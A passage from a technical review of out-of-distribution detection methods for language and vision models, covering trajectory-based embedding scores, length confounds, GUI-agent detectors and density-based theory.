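*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) follows the embeddings from token to token at a single layer. The method puts a text's token embeddings side by side in a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how strongly the embeddings extend along perpendicular directions. The D-Score is the number of singular values that are at least 1/τ times the largest one, where τ is a chosen tolerance, not Kendall's τ. If the singular values are 10, 6, 3 and 1 and τ is 4, the cutoff is 2.5 and the D-Score is 3.

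The D-Score is based on the idea that an unsupported claim may activate extra directions if it conflicts with information in the model. On FAVA-Annotation, a set of model outputs with factual errors marked by people, the D-Score had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.67 for three open models. On summaries from RAGTruth, which marks claims that the source text doesn't support, its AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.62. The D-Score did better than the other methods in the comparison but would still make many errors in practice.

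They may also be somewhat optimistic, because Raimondi and colleagues report results from each model's best layer and, as they note, a working detector would have to fix the layer in advance. They also note that long or complex texts can have high D-Scores too. For example, a text of ten tokens can't score above 10, while one of 300 tokens can.

The D-Score doesn't depend on the order of the token embeddings, because rearranging the columns of a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, although Raimondi and colleagues describe the score as a property of a trajectory. It also doesn't use a reference set, so a high value can't show that a text is unlike the training data.

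## Do trajectory scores hold up on other tasks and under length control?

Trajectory scores have performed poorly outside the original maths experiment. The TV Score was only slightly better than chance for agents that operate phones and computers, and a version for input text ranked toxic messages as more normal than harmless ones. Differences in text length also made some trajectory scores look much better than they were and others much worse. These tests didn't repeat the maths experiment, so they limit how widely its result applies but don't overturn it.

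### Agents that operate phones and computers

An agent for graphical interfaces receives a screenshot and an instruction, and responds with an action such as a click at certain coordinates. In *GEM*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, on AITZ, a dataset covering more than 70 Android apps. They used AITZ's test set as the ID data and eight other datasets as the OOD data: four from smartphones, two from desktop computers and two from web browsers. The table gives the average AUROC of each existing score they tried.

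| Score | Smartphone | Computer | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Score | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Distance from the mean, last layer | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Distance from the mean, best layer | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the likeliest output | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The distances are Euclidean, not Mahalanobis. The best layer had an advantage because Wu and colleagues chose it by its AUROC on validation data, and computing AUROC requires examples of OOD inputs. The best layer was the ninth of 28 for four of the eight datasets.

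Wu and colleagues suggest that the TV Score fails because agents reason in much the same way whatever is on the screen. Yet the agents' outputs are commands such as CLICK or SCROLL, followed by coordinates or a few words, so they share many tokens, as maths answers do. This pattern collapse should make trajectories especially useful here.

It's uncertain which version of the TV Score they tested. The formula in their appendix, like the pseudocode for the original method, averages the squared distances at each layer instead of the changes between layers. If they computed that average, their results provide little evidence about volatility. The two papers also share an author, Zhuosheng Zhang, so the test isn't entirely independent.

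### GEM's Gaussian mixture

Wu and colleagues propose a detector, GEM, which uses only the distance from the mean but allows several normal ranges for that distance.

1. Run the training screenshots and instructions through the model and take their embeddings from one encoder layer.
2. Compute the mean embedding and every embedding's Euclidean distance from it.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, to these distances. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra curves, determines how many curves to use.
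4. Accept a new input if its distance lies within three standard deviations of the centre of any curve, and flag it otherwise.

Suppose the curves have centres at 10 and 20 and standard deviations of 1. GEM then accepts distances from 7 to 13 and from 17 to 23. It flags an input at distance 15, even though many training inputs are further from the mean, and flags one at distance 2 for being too close to the mean. However, it accepts any input at distance 10, even in a direction with no training data.

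GEM gives a decision rather than a score, so Wu and colleagues report its accuracy instead of an AUROC. GEM classified every input correctly in the comparisons with five of the eight datasets, and its accuracy was 99.4% on a sixth. Accuracy this high suggests that the datasets differ in some easily detected way, perhaps in screenshot format.

GEM was 89.5% accurate on Omniact and 96.9% accurate on ScreenSpot, the two desktop datasets, but it missed many of the OOD tasks. Its decisions on the AITZ test set are the same in every comparison, and its perfect results in other comparisons imply that it flagged none of those inputs by mistake. All of its errors on the desktop datasets must therefore be OOD tasks that it accepted. The published precision and recall imply that it accepted about 44% of the Omniact tasks and 46% of the ScreenSpot tasks. Accuracy stays high because ID inputs outnumber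 OOD ones. A detector that accepted every input would have been about 93% accurate on ScreenSpot.

Wu and colleagues tried GEM with nine models. It worked well with five, but its accuracy on smartphone data was only 29% to 33% with the other four. They point out that two of those four were pretrained on most of the smartphone datasets, and they attribute the other two failures to coarser image features.

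Within AITZ, the agent tended to choose the right action more often on inputs further from the mean, so a large distance wasn't a sign that it would fail, either. Handing the steps that GEM flagged to GPT-4o raised the share of correct steps from 49.4% to 58.8% on a mixture of AITZ and one OOD dataset. GPT-4o might also have done better than the agent on steps that GEM didn't flag, so this gain doesn't measure detection alone.

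### Matching texts by length

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested whether trajectory scores detect anything beyond text length. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B. The four tasks were to find toxic chatbot conversations, jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a chatbot's restrictions), hateful tweets and spam text messages. In each task, the ordinary texts were the ID data.

Saghir adapted two existing scores from generated answers to input texts and added a third.

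- Input-TV applies a version of the TV Score to the embeddings of the input tokens.
- Input-D²H does the same with D²HScore, which combines the tokens' spread with their movement between layers. Low values count as OOD, because D²HScore treats high values as a sign of a faithful answer.
- The trajectory distance is the Mahalanobis distance of nine features that summarise an input's path. For example, some measure how much the embeddings change direction between layers, and others compare the outputs of the model's attention and feed-forward components.

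In three of the four tasks, the OOD texts were on average more than twice as long as the ID texts, so a score could separate the two just by reflecting length. Saghir controlled for this by matching the texts on length.

1. Pool the ID and OOD texts and sort them into about ten bins by token count, with roughly the same number of texts in each.
2. Discard any bin that contains only one of the two classes.
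3. From each remaining bin, randomly draw equal numbers of ID and OOD texts.
4. Combine the selected texts and compute the AUROC, leaving every score unchanged.
5. Repeat the draw with five random seeds and average the results.

Suppose that 80 of 100 ordinary messages are short and 20 are long, while 20 of 100 spam messages are short and 80 are long. A score that is 1 for long messages and 0 for short ones has an AUROC of 0.80. Matching the classes by length keeps 20 messages of each class in each length group and discards the other 120. The AUROC then falls to 0.50.

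The table shows Saghir's results before and after matching.

| Task | Input-D²H | Input-TV | Trajectory distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chats | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.311 → 0.411 | 0.419 → 0.420 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.300 → 0.533 | 0.765 → 0.850 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.551 → 0.514 | 0.395 → 0.415 | 0.379 → 0.395 |
| Spam | 0.919 → 0.530 | 0.528 → 0.805 | 0.828 → 0.848 |

Input-D²H looked like an excellent spam detector, but nearly all of its success disappeared after length matching. One unusual token can make the spread depend on length. Suppose all the tokens in a text share the same embedding except one, which is 100 units away. The average distance from the mean is 18 if the text has ten tokens but only 4.9 if it has forty. The smaller spread makes the longer text look more like OOD data, and the spam messages were usually longer.

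Length had the opposite effect on Input-TV. Averages over more tokens tend to be less noisy, which may give longer texts smoother paths and therefore lower scores. Before matching, this would have made the longer spam messages look normal. After matching, Input-TV detected spam fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.805. It was still below chance on toxic chats and hateful tweets, with 95% confidence intervals entirely below 0.5.

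Matching kept only 30% of the spam data for the trajectory distance, so the result applies to messages of lengths that both classes share. Texts within a bin can still differ somewhat in length, although using between five and twenty bins changed the trajectory distance's AUROC by at most 0.021.

### How Input-TV differs from the original TV Score

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the ID problems and tracked its answer tokens, whereas Saghir tracked the input tokens through a pretrained model without this fine-tuning. If early stabilisation comes from training repeatedly on a few hundred problems, there is no reason to expect it in Saghir's experiment.

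The distance at each layer also differs from the published formula. Input-TV uses a separate variance for each coordinate instead of a full covariance matrix, and combines the coordinates as

dₗ = √( Σⱼ ( (yⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ² )² )

where yⱼ is coordinate j of the input's average embedding at layer l, and μⱼ and σⱼ² are that coordinate's mean and variance in the ID data. If 100 coordinates each deviate by one standard deviation, dₗ is 10. If a single coordinate deviates by ten standard deviations, dₗ is 100. The squared Mahalanobis distance for uncorrelated coordinates would be 100 in both cases, so Input-TV gives more weight to deviations concentrated in a few coordinates.

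Saghir says this formula follows the code that Wang and colleagues released. If their experiments used that code, they avoided inverting a covariance matrix that 600 problems are too few to estimate, but their published formula doesn't describe what they measured.

Saghir's results are therefore evidence against using volatility as a general OOD score for input text. They don't show that the TV Score fails on generated maths answers, but they make length a more serious concern there, because MultiArith answers are short numbers and MATH answers can be longer expressions. Comparing answers with the same number of tokens would test whether length contributed to the original result.

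### Useful features with a backward ranking

The trajectory distance stayed below chance on toxic chats and hateful tweets even after length matching. To check whether its nine features contained any useful information, Saghir trained a linear classifier on them with labelled examples and tested it on new texts from the same sources.

On hateful tweets, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.644 and the distance had one of 0.444. On toxic chats, the figures were 0.656 and 0.457. The classifier is weak by most standards, but it shows that the features distinguish the groups to some extent. The distance uses the same features but puts the groups in the wrong order.

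Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on hateful tweets to 0.556 but lower the AUROC on new spam data from 0.742 to 0.258. Choosing the right direction for a task requires labelled examples, and with those one could train a classifier instead.

The reversal can occur because a group's average distance from the reference mean depends on its spread as well as its centre. Let a group have mean ν and let the reference data have mean μ. For ordinary distance, the same algebra as for W₂ from a single point gives

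average squared distance = ‖ν − μ‖² + average of ‖z − ν‖²

The first term is the squared distance between the centres, and the second is the group's spread around its own centre. The same identity holds for the Mahalanobis distance if both terms use the reference covariance matrix.

Suppose ID inputs have a centre term of 0 and a spread term of 9, while OOD inputs have a centre term of 1 and a spread term of 5. The average squared distance is then 9 for ID inputs and 6 for OOD inputs, so the OOD inputs are closer on average even though their centre is further away. If both groups are normally distributed along a single direction, the AUROC is about 0.44.

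Saghir found this pattern in the toxic and hateful texts. Their centres were further from the reference mean than those of new ID texts, but their spread was smaller. This resembles the earlier example of twenty articles that all lay close to the BBC mean. Hateful tweets may be less varied than ordinary tweets, in which case the low distance is correct and the problem is that the test labels them OOD.

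### What happens when the spread is equal

Saghir tested the role of spread directly by scaling every OOD point's distance from its group's centre by the same factor, so that both groups had the same spread. In the example, the factor is √(9/5), or about 1.34. This raises the OOD average to 1 + 9 = 10, above the ID average of 9, and the AUROC to about 0.52.

The table shows the effect on real data. Civil Comments is a collection of online comments, and the toxic ones are the OOD data. The second and third columns give the OOD value minus the ID value.

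| Data | Centre term | Spread term | Original AUROC | AUROC with equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chats | +0.7 | −2.4 | 0.457 | 0.572 |
| Hateful tweets | +0.4 | −2.1 | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.1 | −1.1 | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | 0.742 | 0.636 |
| Civil Comments | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0.467 | 0.488 |

Equalising the spread improved detection of toxic chats and hateful tweets but made spam harder to detect, because spam messages were more varied than ordinary ones and that variety had helped to identify them. The changes for jailbreaks and Civil Comments were too small to be conclusive, and only 18 jailbreak prompts remained after matching.

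On Civil Comments, the OOD group had the larger average squared distance after the change, but the AUROC was still below 0.5. A few very distant points can raise an average without changing many of the pairwise comparisons that determine the AUROC. Equalising the spread isn't a practical fix, because it requires knowing which inputs are OOD, and the altered features may not correspond to any real text.

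Another possible fix is to flag unusually low distances as well as unusually high ones. Saghir tried a version of this by estimating how common each distance was among ID texts. It raised the AUROC on Civil Comments only from 0.468 to 0.502. In development tests, it lowered the AUROC from 0.748 to 0.666 on jailbreaks and from 0.831 to 0.691 on spam.

### How common the reversal is

The reversal also appeared in data that had not been used to choose the features. For Civil Comments, Saghir fixed the method before extracting features from the official test set, and the 95% interval for the AUROC was 0.448 to 0.487. An earlier validation stage had been inconclusive. On a set of ironic tweets, with other tweets as the ID data, the distance had an AUROC of 0.435, and a classifier trained on the same features scored 0.614.

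The trajectory distance was still clearly better than chance in five of ten further evaluations, and the other five were inconclusive. A nearest-neighbour score on last-layer embeddings also did poorly on new toxic chats. Its AUROC was 0.302, even lower than the trajectory distance's 0.457.

The last-layer score was much better than the trajectory distance when the OOD data differed in topic or kind of request. With world news as the ID data and sports news as the OOD data, its AUROC was 0.904, compared with 0.681 for the trajectory distance. It also did better on the other five datasets of this type, including requests to virtual assistants and bank customers' questions. These comparisons used Saghir's nine features rather than the TV Score, but they show that a trajectory score can discard information that a single layer contains.

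Saghir's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the models had only 360 million to 4 billion parameters. Four other models gave much the same pattern as Qwen3-0.6B on the original four tasks, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but these results provide little evidence about much larger models. The OOD classes also come from labels such as "toxic" and "spam". A text with one of these labels isn't necessarily unlike the reference data, and the model might still handle it well.

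### Reasoning models

Recent experiments have tested trajectory scores related to the TV Score on reasoning models, which write long solutions before they answer. These experiments mostly test how well the scores predict whether an answer is correct.

One such score is Chain-of-Embedding (CoE), which shares some authors with the TV Score. CoE averages the token embeddings at each layer, then measures how far this average moves and how much its direction changes between neighbouring layers (*Beyond Speedup*, 2026). A version called CoE-R adds the two changes with fixed weights and averages the sums over the layers. Unlike the TV Score, it uses no reference data.

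Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, tested CoE-R on five reasoning models and two models without reasoning training. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct from incorrect answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The last column uses only output length, treating shorter outputs as more likely to be correct.

| Model | CoE-R | Output length |
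|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (no reasoning training) | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (no reasoning training) | 0.68 | 0.79 |

CoE-R was below chance on four of the five reasoning models but worked fairly well on the two non-reasoning models. Output length did better than CoE-R on every reasoning model and can be measured without access to the embeddings. Furuya and Tanimura's score, which follows embeddings from token to token and gives more weight to the layers that change most, had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.78 on the reasoning models, about the same as output length. In a test on Qwen3-4B, it still predicted correctness among outputs of similar length, so it doesn't just measure length.

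A signal based on the model's uncertainty had a similar transfer problem. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) reproduced an earlier finding that how uncertainty changes over a solution helps predict whether the solution is correct. The finding held for three ordinary instruction-following models, but in a model trained on another model's reasoning, the signal appeared in only about 1% of solutions, too few to be of much use.

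Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* that length can even reverse a conclusion about reasoning models. They followed embeddings from token to token at a fixed layer and measured directness, the distance between a path's start and end divided by its total length. A path with four steps of length 1 that ends 2 units from its start has a directness of 0.5. If every step went in a random direction, a path of n steps would have a directness of about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.01 for 10,000. Longer solutions therefore tend to look less direct whatever the model is doing.

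Gjølbye and colleagues fitted a line that predicts directness from the logarithm of the solution's length, then used only the difference between actual and predicted directness. On competitive programming problems, this correction changed the median rank correlation between difficulty and directness across six reasoning models from −0.73 to +0.41. Harder problems seemed to produce more wandering paths before the correction, but they produced more direct ones after it. For comparable models without reasoning training, the corrected median was close to zero. In mathematics, the corrected correlations were weak for both kinds of model, at +0.05 and −0.11.

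A detector of reasoning errors can itself fail on OOD data. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) presents a method that looks for the first mistake in a solution by measuring abrupt changes in the embedding trajectory. One version needs labels for the solution it is checking, and it transferred well between models and datasets. A developer could deploy only the version without labels. That version beat the other methods on data like its training data, but its performance collapsed when the data changed.

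## Does a large feature distance show that an input is unlike the training data?

A large feature distance shows only that a model's features for an input are unusual. Whether it also suggests a different source depends on how often inputs from other sources have large distances. Suppose 5% of BBC articles exceed a distance threshold. If 30% of CNN articles exceed it, crossing the threshold multiplies the odds that an article is from CNN by 6. If only 2% of CNN articles exceed it, which can happen when they form a tight group, crossing it multiplies those odds by 0.4.

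### Features, uncertainty and origin

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the standard detectors measure the wrong quantity.

1. The aim of OOD detection is to establish whether an input came from a different distribution.
2. A feature score, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training inputs.
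3. An uncertainty score, such as the highest class probability, measures how unsure the model is about which of its known labels applies.
4. A classifier trained only on the known classes has no reason to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.
5. Some OOD inputs will therefore have ordinary features or confident labels, and refining the score won't reliably find them.

Feature scores work only if OOD features lie relatively far from training features. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) states this assumption and notes that near-OOD data often violates it.

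To illustrate step 4, Li and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It classified these with 95% accuracy, but its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, the OOD class. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

They also examined four ImageNet classifiers, using ImageNet-OOD, a set of images of objects outside the 1,000 categories. To test how well the features distinguished ID from OOD images, they trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both groups, but it could not fully separate them. They then recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using only the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 principal components, choosing the number that gave the best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, choosing the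 number this way requires OOD examples, and the choice may not work for other OOD datasets. With one model, the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made two other OOD datasets harder to detect.

The error that no feature-based method can avoid may be smaller than Li and colleagues estimate. They call the linear classifier's remaining error irreducible for every such method, but other methods can sometimes separate inputs that a linear classifier cannot. In the earlier example of reference embeddings on a circle, no straight line separates the circle from an input at its centre, while a nearest-neighbour score does so perfectly.

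Uncertainty scores fail when a model is unsure about ImageNet images or confident about OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes the correct label ambiguous. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to separate only these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was around 0.6. A ResNet-50 also often gave very confident predictions for images of striped textures, which belong to none of its classes. When the threshold on the highest class probability was set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, an average of 66.5% of OOD images were also accepted across 14 models and three OOD datasets.

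A detector can score badly because the test wrongly labels familiar data as OOD. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector on scanned documents. Memos were the supposed OOD class, but the model had learned to recognise them in training, and the detector's reference set still contained them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. This mistake seems to be rare in standard benchmarks. A check for it flagged only one of 24 dataset pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes that result to the difficulty of the pair.

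In 19 settings without this mistake, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, higher than detectors that didn't use those labels. The gap varied widely. For memos, the classifier reached 0.985 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.937, so memos were detectable even without OOD labels. For posts about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 0.882 and the detectors only 0.51 to 0.60.

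### Larger models and other repairs

Near-OOD detection improves slowly as models and their training data grow. With the highest class probability as the score, ResNet-18 accepted 83.2% of ImageNet-OOD images. The largest model that Li and colleagues tested, a DINOv2 vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, still accepted 56.2%. On its features, even the linear classifier with OOD labels had an AUROC more than five percentage points below perfect, and the best ordinary detector did worse.

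Some of the gain from pretraining comes from exposure to the OOD data. The ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection used to pretrain some of the most accurate models. In a comparison of 54 models, AUROC was much higher for those pretrained on this collection, although their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same as that of similar models. Models that had already seen the images could more easily recognise them as outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

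Li and colleagues also tested several changes to training:

- Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about a collection of OOD images. It improved detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on changed versions of the known classes.
- An extra "other" class helps if the OOD examples in training resemble those in use. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", also recognised bottles and cans as "other". It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
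- Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the model's own parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulates, so in their experiment detection got worse with more data.

### If failure matters more than origin

A detector that accepts an input from a new class has failed even if users only care whether the model will get the input wrong, and not where it came from. A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "truck" gets every dog wrong, so a detector that accepts a dog has missed a certain error. If the OOD images in the 14-model test really show no known class, 66.5% is also the share of errors on those images that went undetected.

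The reply is stronger when the labels stay the same. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained on MultiNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The OOD data included SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions. Four uncertainty scores accepted between 95.0% and 95.7% of these pairs, no better than a random score, which would accept 95%. But SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, and the paper doesn't report BART's accuracy on it. If BART was usually right, its confidence was justified, and flagging those pairs would have meant rejecting mostly correct answers.

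The reply holds in general only if the scores predict failure well, and distance scores often don't. The TV Score, for example, was far better at separating MultiArith from MATH than at predicting which answers were correct. A high AUROC for telling datasets apart is therefore weak evidence that a score predicts failures, so a score meant for that purpose should be tested on failures.

### High density in the wrong place

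Another approach is to train a generative model to estimate the probability density of the ID data and flag inputs with low estimated density. This can fail, as when Glow assigns higher likelihoods to house numbers than to its own training images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) proves that, for a simplified form of Glow, this reversal would persist whatever values the model's parameters took. The paper also reports that models trained on pictures of clothing assign higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, and that models trained on celebrity faces assign higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces.

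The location and variance of the data partly explain this. Suppose each of the 3,072 pixel values in an ID image independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the OOD images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, they lie closer to the centre, where the ID density is highest. Their average log density is therefore higher than that of the ID images by 3,072 × (1 − 0.25) / 2 = 1,152. As with Saghir's toxic messages, the OOD group looks normal because it varies less.

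The region where the density is highest can have so little volume that almost no data lies there, as in the earlier example with 1,024 dimensions. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) notes that likelihoods "do not reveal where the probability mass is concentrated". The typical set is the region that contains nearly all of the mass, which in that example is a thin shell about 32 units from the mean.

The test by Nalisnick and colleagues, which also rejects batches with unusually high likelihoods, uses this. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, but only 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. CIFAR photographs were harder to detect with Glow trained on celebrity faces, because their likelihoods overlapped heavily with those of the faces. The overlap was smaller for two other kinds of generative model, so the result depends on the model as well as the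 data.

Whether an input is typical also depends on which property one checks. In 1,024 dimensions, the vector (1, 1, …, 1) has a length of 32, which is typical. But its coordinates average 1, while for ID inputs that average has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/32, so the vector's average is 32 standard deviations from the mean. The zero vector has a typical average but a very atypical length. Li and colleagues point out that the ID data don't determine which property matters.

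### Density depends on the coordinates

Even a perfect density model has a more basic difficulty. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that re-expressing the same data in different coordinates can change which inputs have low density. Suppose a photograph's brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. One program stores x, another x² and a third x⁴, and one can recover x from any of them. The density of each stored value is 2x divided by the rate at which that value changes with x.

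| Stored value | Density of a photograph with x = 0.1 | Density of a photograph with x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

The darker photograph is the more unusual of the two in the first row but the more normal in the last. In the middle row the density is the same everywhere, so it can't be used to rank photographs. Replacing each value with the share of the data below it gives any continuous distribution on a line this constant density.

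Linear changes of coordinates don't have this effect, because they multiply every density by the same constant. A network's layers are not linear, which is one reason the same input can look normal at one layer and odd at another. The 2020 paper concludes that anomaly detection needs explicit prior knowledge of what should count as anomalous. Choosing pixels or a particular model's embeddings already brings in some of this knowledge, though seldom deliberately.

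A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because the change of coordinates affects both densities equally. It is also the quantity that Bayes' rule requires:

odds that x is OOD = (odds before seeing x) × (density of x under the OOD distribution) / (density of x under the ID distribution)

Li and colleagues give an example in which the ID data follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and the OOD data one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The ratio of OOD density to ID density rises with x, so the best detector gives larger values higher scores, and its AUROC is 0.92. A detector that uses a perfect model of the ID density to score inputs by how unlikely they are gives high scores to values far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is only 0.86. A normal distribution centred far to the left would fit the ID data very badly, but using it in the same way would rank inputs almost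 exactly as the best detector does.

Similar conflicts occur with real features. The class-based Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a density model with one Gaussian per class. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of such a model with one that has equal variance in every direction. As they did so, the model fitted ResNet-50's ImageNet features less well but detected ImageNet-OOD images better at every step.

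### What one can learn from ID data alone

Calculating the ratio requires the OOD distribution, which developers seldom know. If the OOD data in the last example had a mean of −2 instead of 2, the detector that scores larger values as more likely to be OOD would have an AUROC of 0.08. The ID data is the same in both cases, so developers can't use it to choose the right detector. A detector that scores inputs by their distance from 0 has an AUROC of 0.86 in both cases, but each case has a better detector.

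Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study such limits in general in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They use a theory in which a problem is learnable if some method, given enough data, will very probably get close to the best achievable result. They prove that OOD detection is not learnable in several settings because it fails a condition that every learnable OOD detection problem must satisfy. They note that the assumptions behind some of these proofs may not hold in practice. The theorems therefore rule out a universal guarantee, but detectors may still work on particular kinds of data.

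Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, get more positive results by relaxing the standard from uniform to non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability means, roughly, that one sample size is enough for every problem of a given type, while non-uniform learnability lets the necessary size depend on the problem. Suppose ID embeddings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 except for one gap, and all OOD inputs fall into the gap. With 1,000 reference inputs, neighbours are about 0.001 apart, so a gap of 0.1 is easy to detect but a gap of 0.0001 is not. A large enough sample will reveal any particular gap, but no single sample size is enough for every possible gap.

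### What counts as OOD for a pretrained language model

For a pretrained language model, the obvious reference is everything it was trained on, but that data is vast and developers often don't disclose it. Suresh and colleagues therefore trained their small model from scratch on stories without typos, so they could be confident that typos were new to it. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, instead estimates how much its images overlap with the training data of open models. It reports with 95% confidence that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of such models. Extending this to closed models requires assuming that their developers used similar data, which outsiders can't check.

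Things other than the input text can also change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet fail when the goals or the form of the interaction change. For example, a model that answers exam questions well might do badly when a user asks the same questions over a long conversation, even if every sentence in the conversation is ordinary.

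Researchers therefore use narrower definitions. The simplest counts an input as OOD if it differs from the fine-tuning data, which the developer has. Saghir defines OOD relative to a stated deployment reference, a sample of the inputs that a system should normally receive. He explicitly states that text can count as OOD even if the model saw it in pretraining. Wang and colleagues count a dataset as OOD if it is beyond the ability of the model before fine-tuning.

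These definitions can classify the same input differently. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on two-step arithmetic problems so that it can tutor pupils, who will ask it all kinds of simple arithmetic questions. Before fine-tuning, the model was bad at arithmetic but could translate simple phrases.

| Input | Outside the fine-tuning data? | Outside the deployment reference? | Beyond the base model's ability? |
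|---|---|---|---|
| A new two-step problem | No | No | Yes |
| A one-step subtraction | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Translate 'good morning' into French" | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column reflects difficulty rather than distance. It labels a problem just like the training problems as OOD, and a request unrelated to arithmetic as in-distribution.

The same confusion affects the evidence that Wang and colleagues give for their choice of datasets. Before fine-tuning, Llama2-7B solved 6 of 1,187 algebra problems from MATH, none of GSM8K's 1,318 problems and 13 of AddSub's 395. GPT2-XL solved no problems in any dataset. The totals for some datasets are inconsistent, but the number of correct answers is always tiny. Llama2-7B solved only seven problems in SingleOp, which includes one where Pamela has 30 bottle caps and Jean takes 26 away. Text about simple subtraction is surely common in pretraining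 data, so the low scores more likely reflect a lack of skill, or an untuned model's failure to give a clear answer, than unfamiliar inputs.

Wang and colleagues don't report the base models' accuracy on MultiArith, their ID dataset. Its problems take two steps, so the base models probably failed on most of them too. If so, the ID data would also be OOD by the same criterion.

The argument is better for GPT2-XL. The model dates from 2019, and MATH and GSM8K came out in 2021, so it can hardly have been trained on them. This doesn't cover AddSub, which dates from 2014. However, the TV Score results don't depend on the ability criterion. All ten OOD datasets are separate from the MultiArith problems used for fine-tuning, so the experiment still measures how well the score detects departures from the fine-tuning data.
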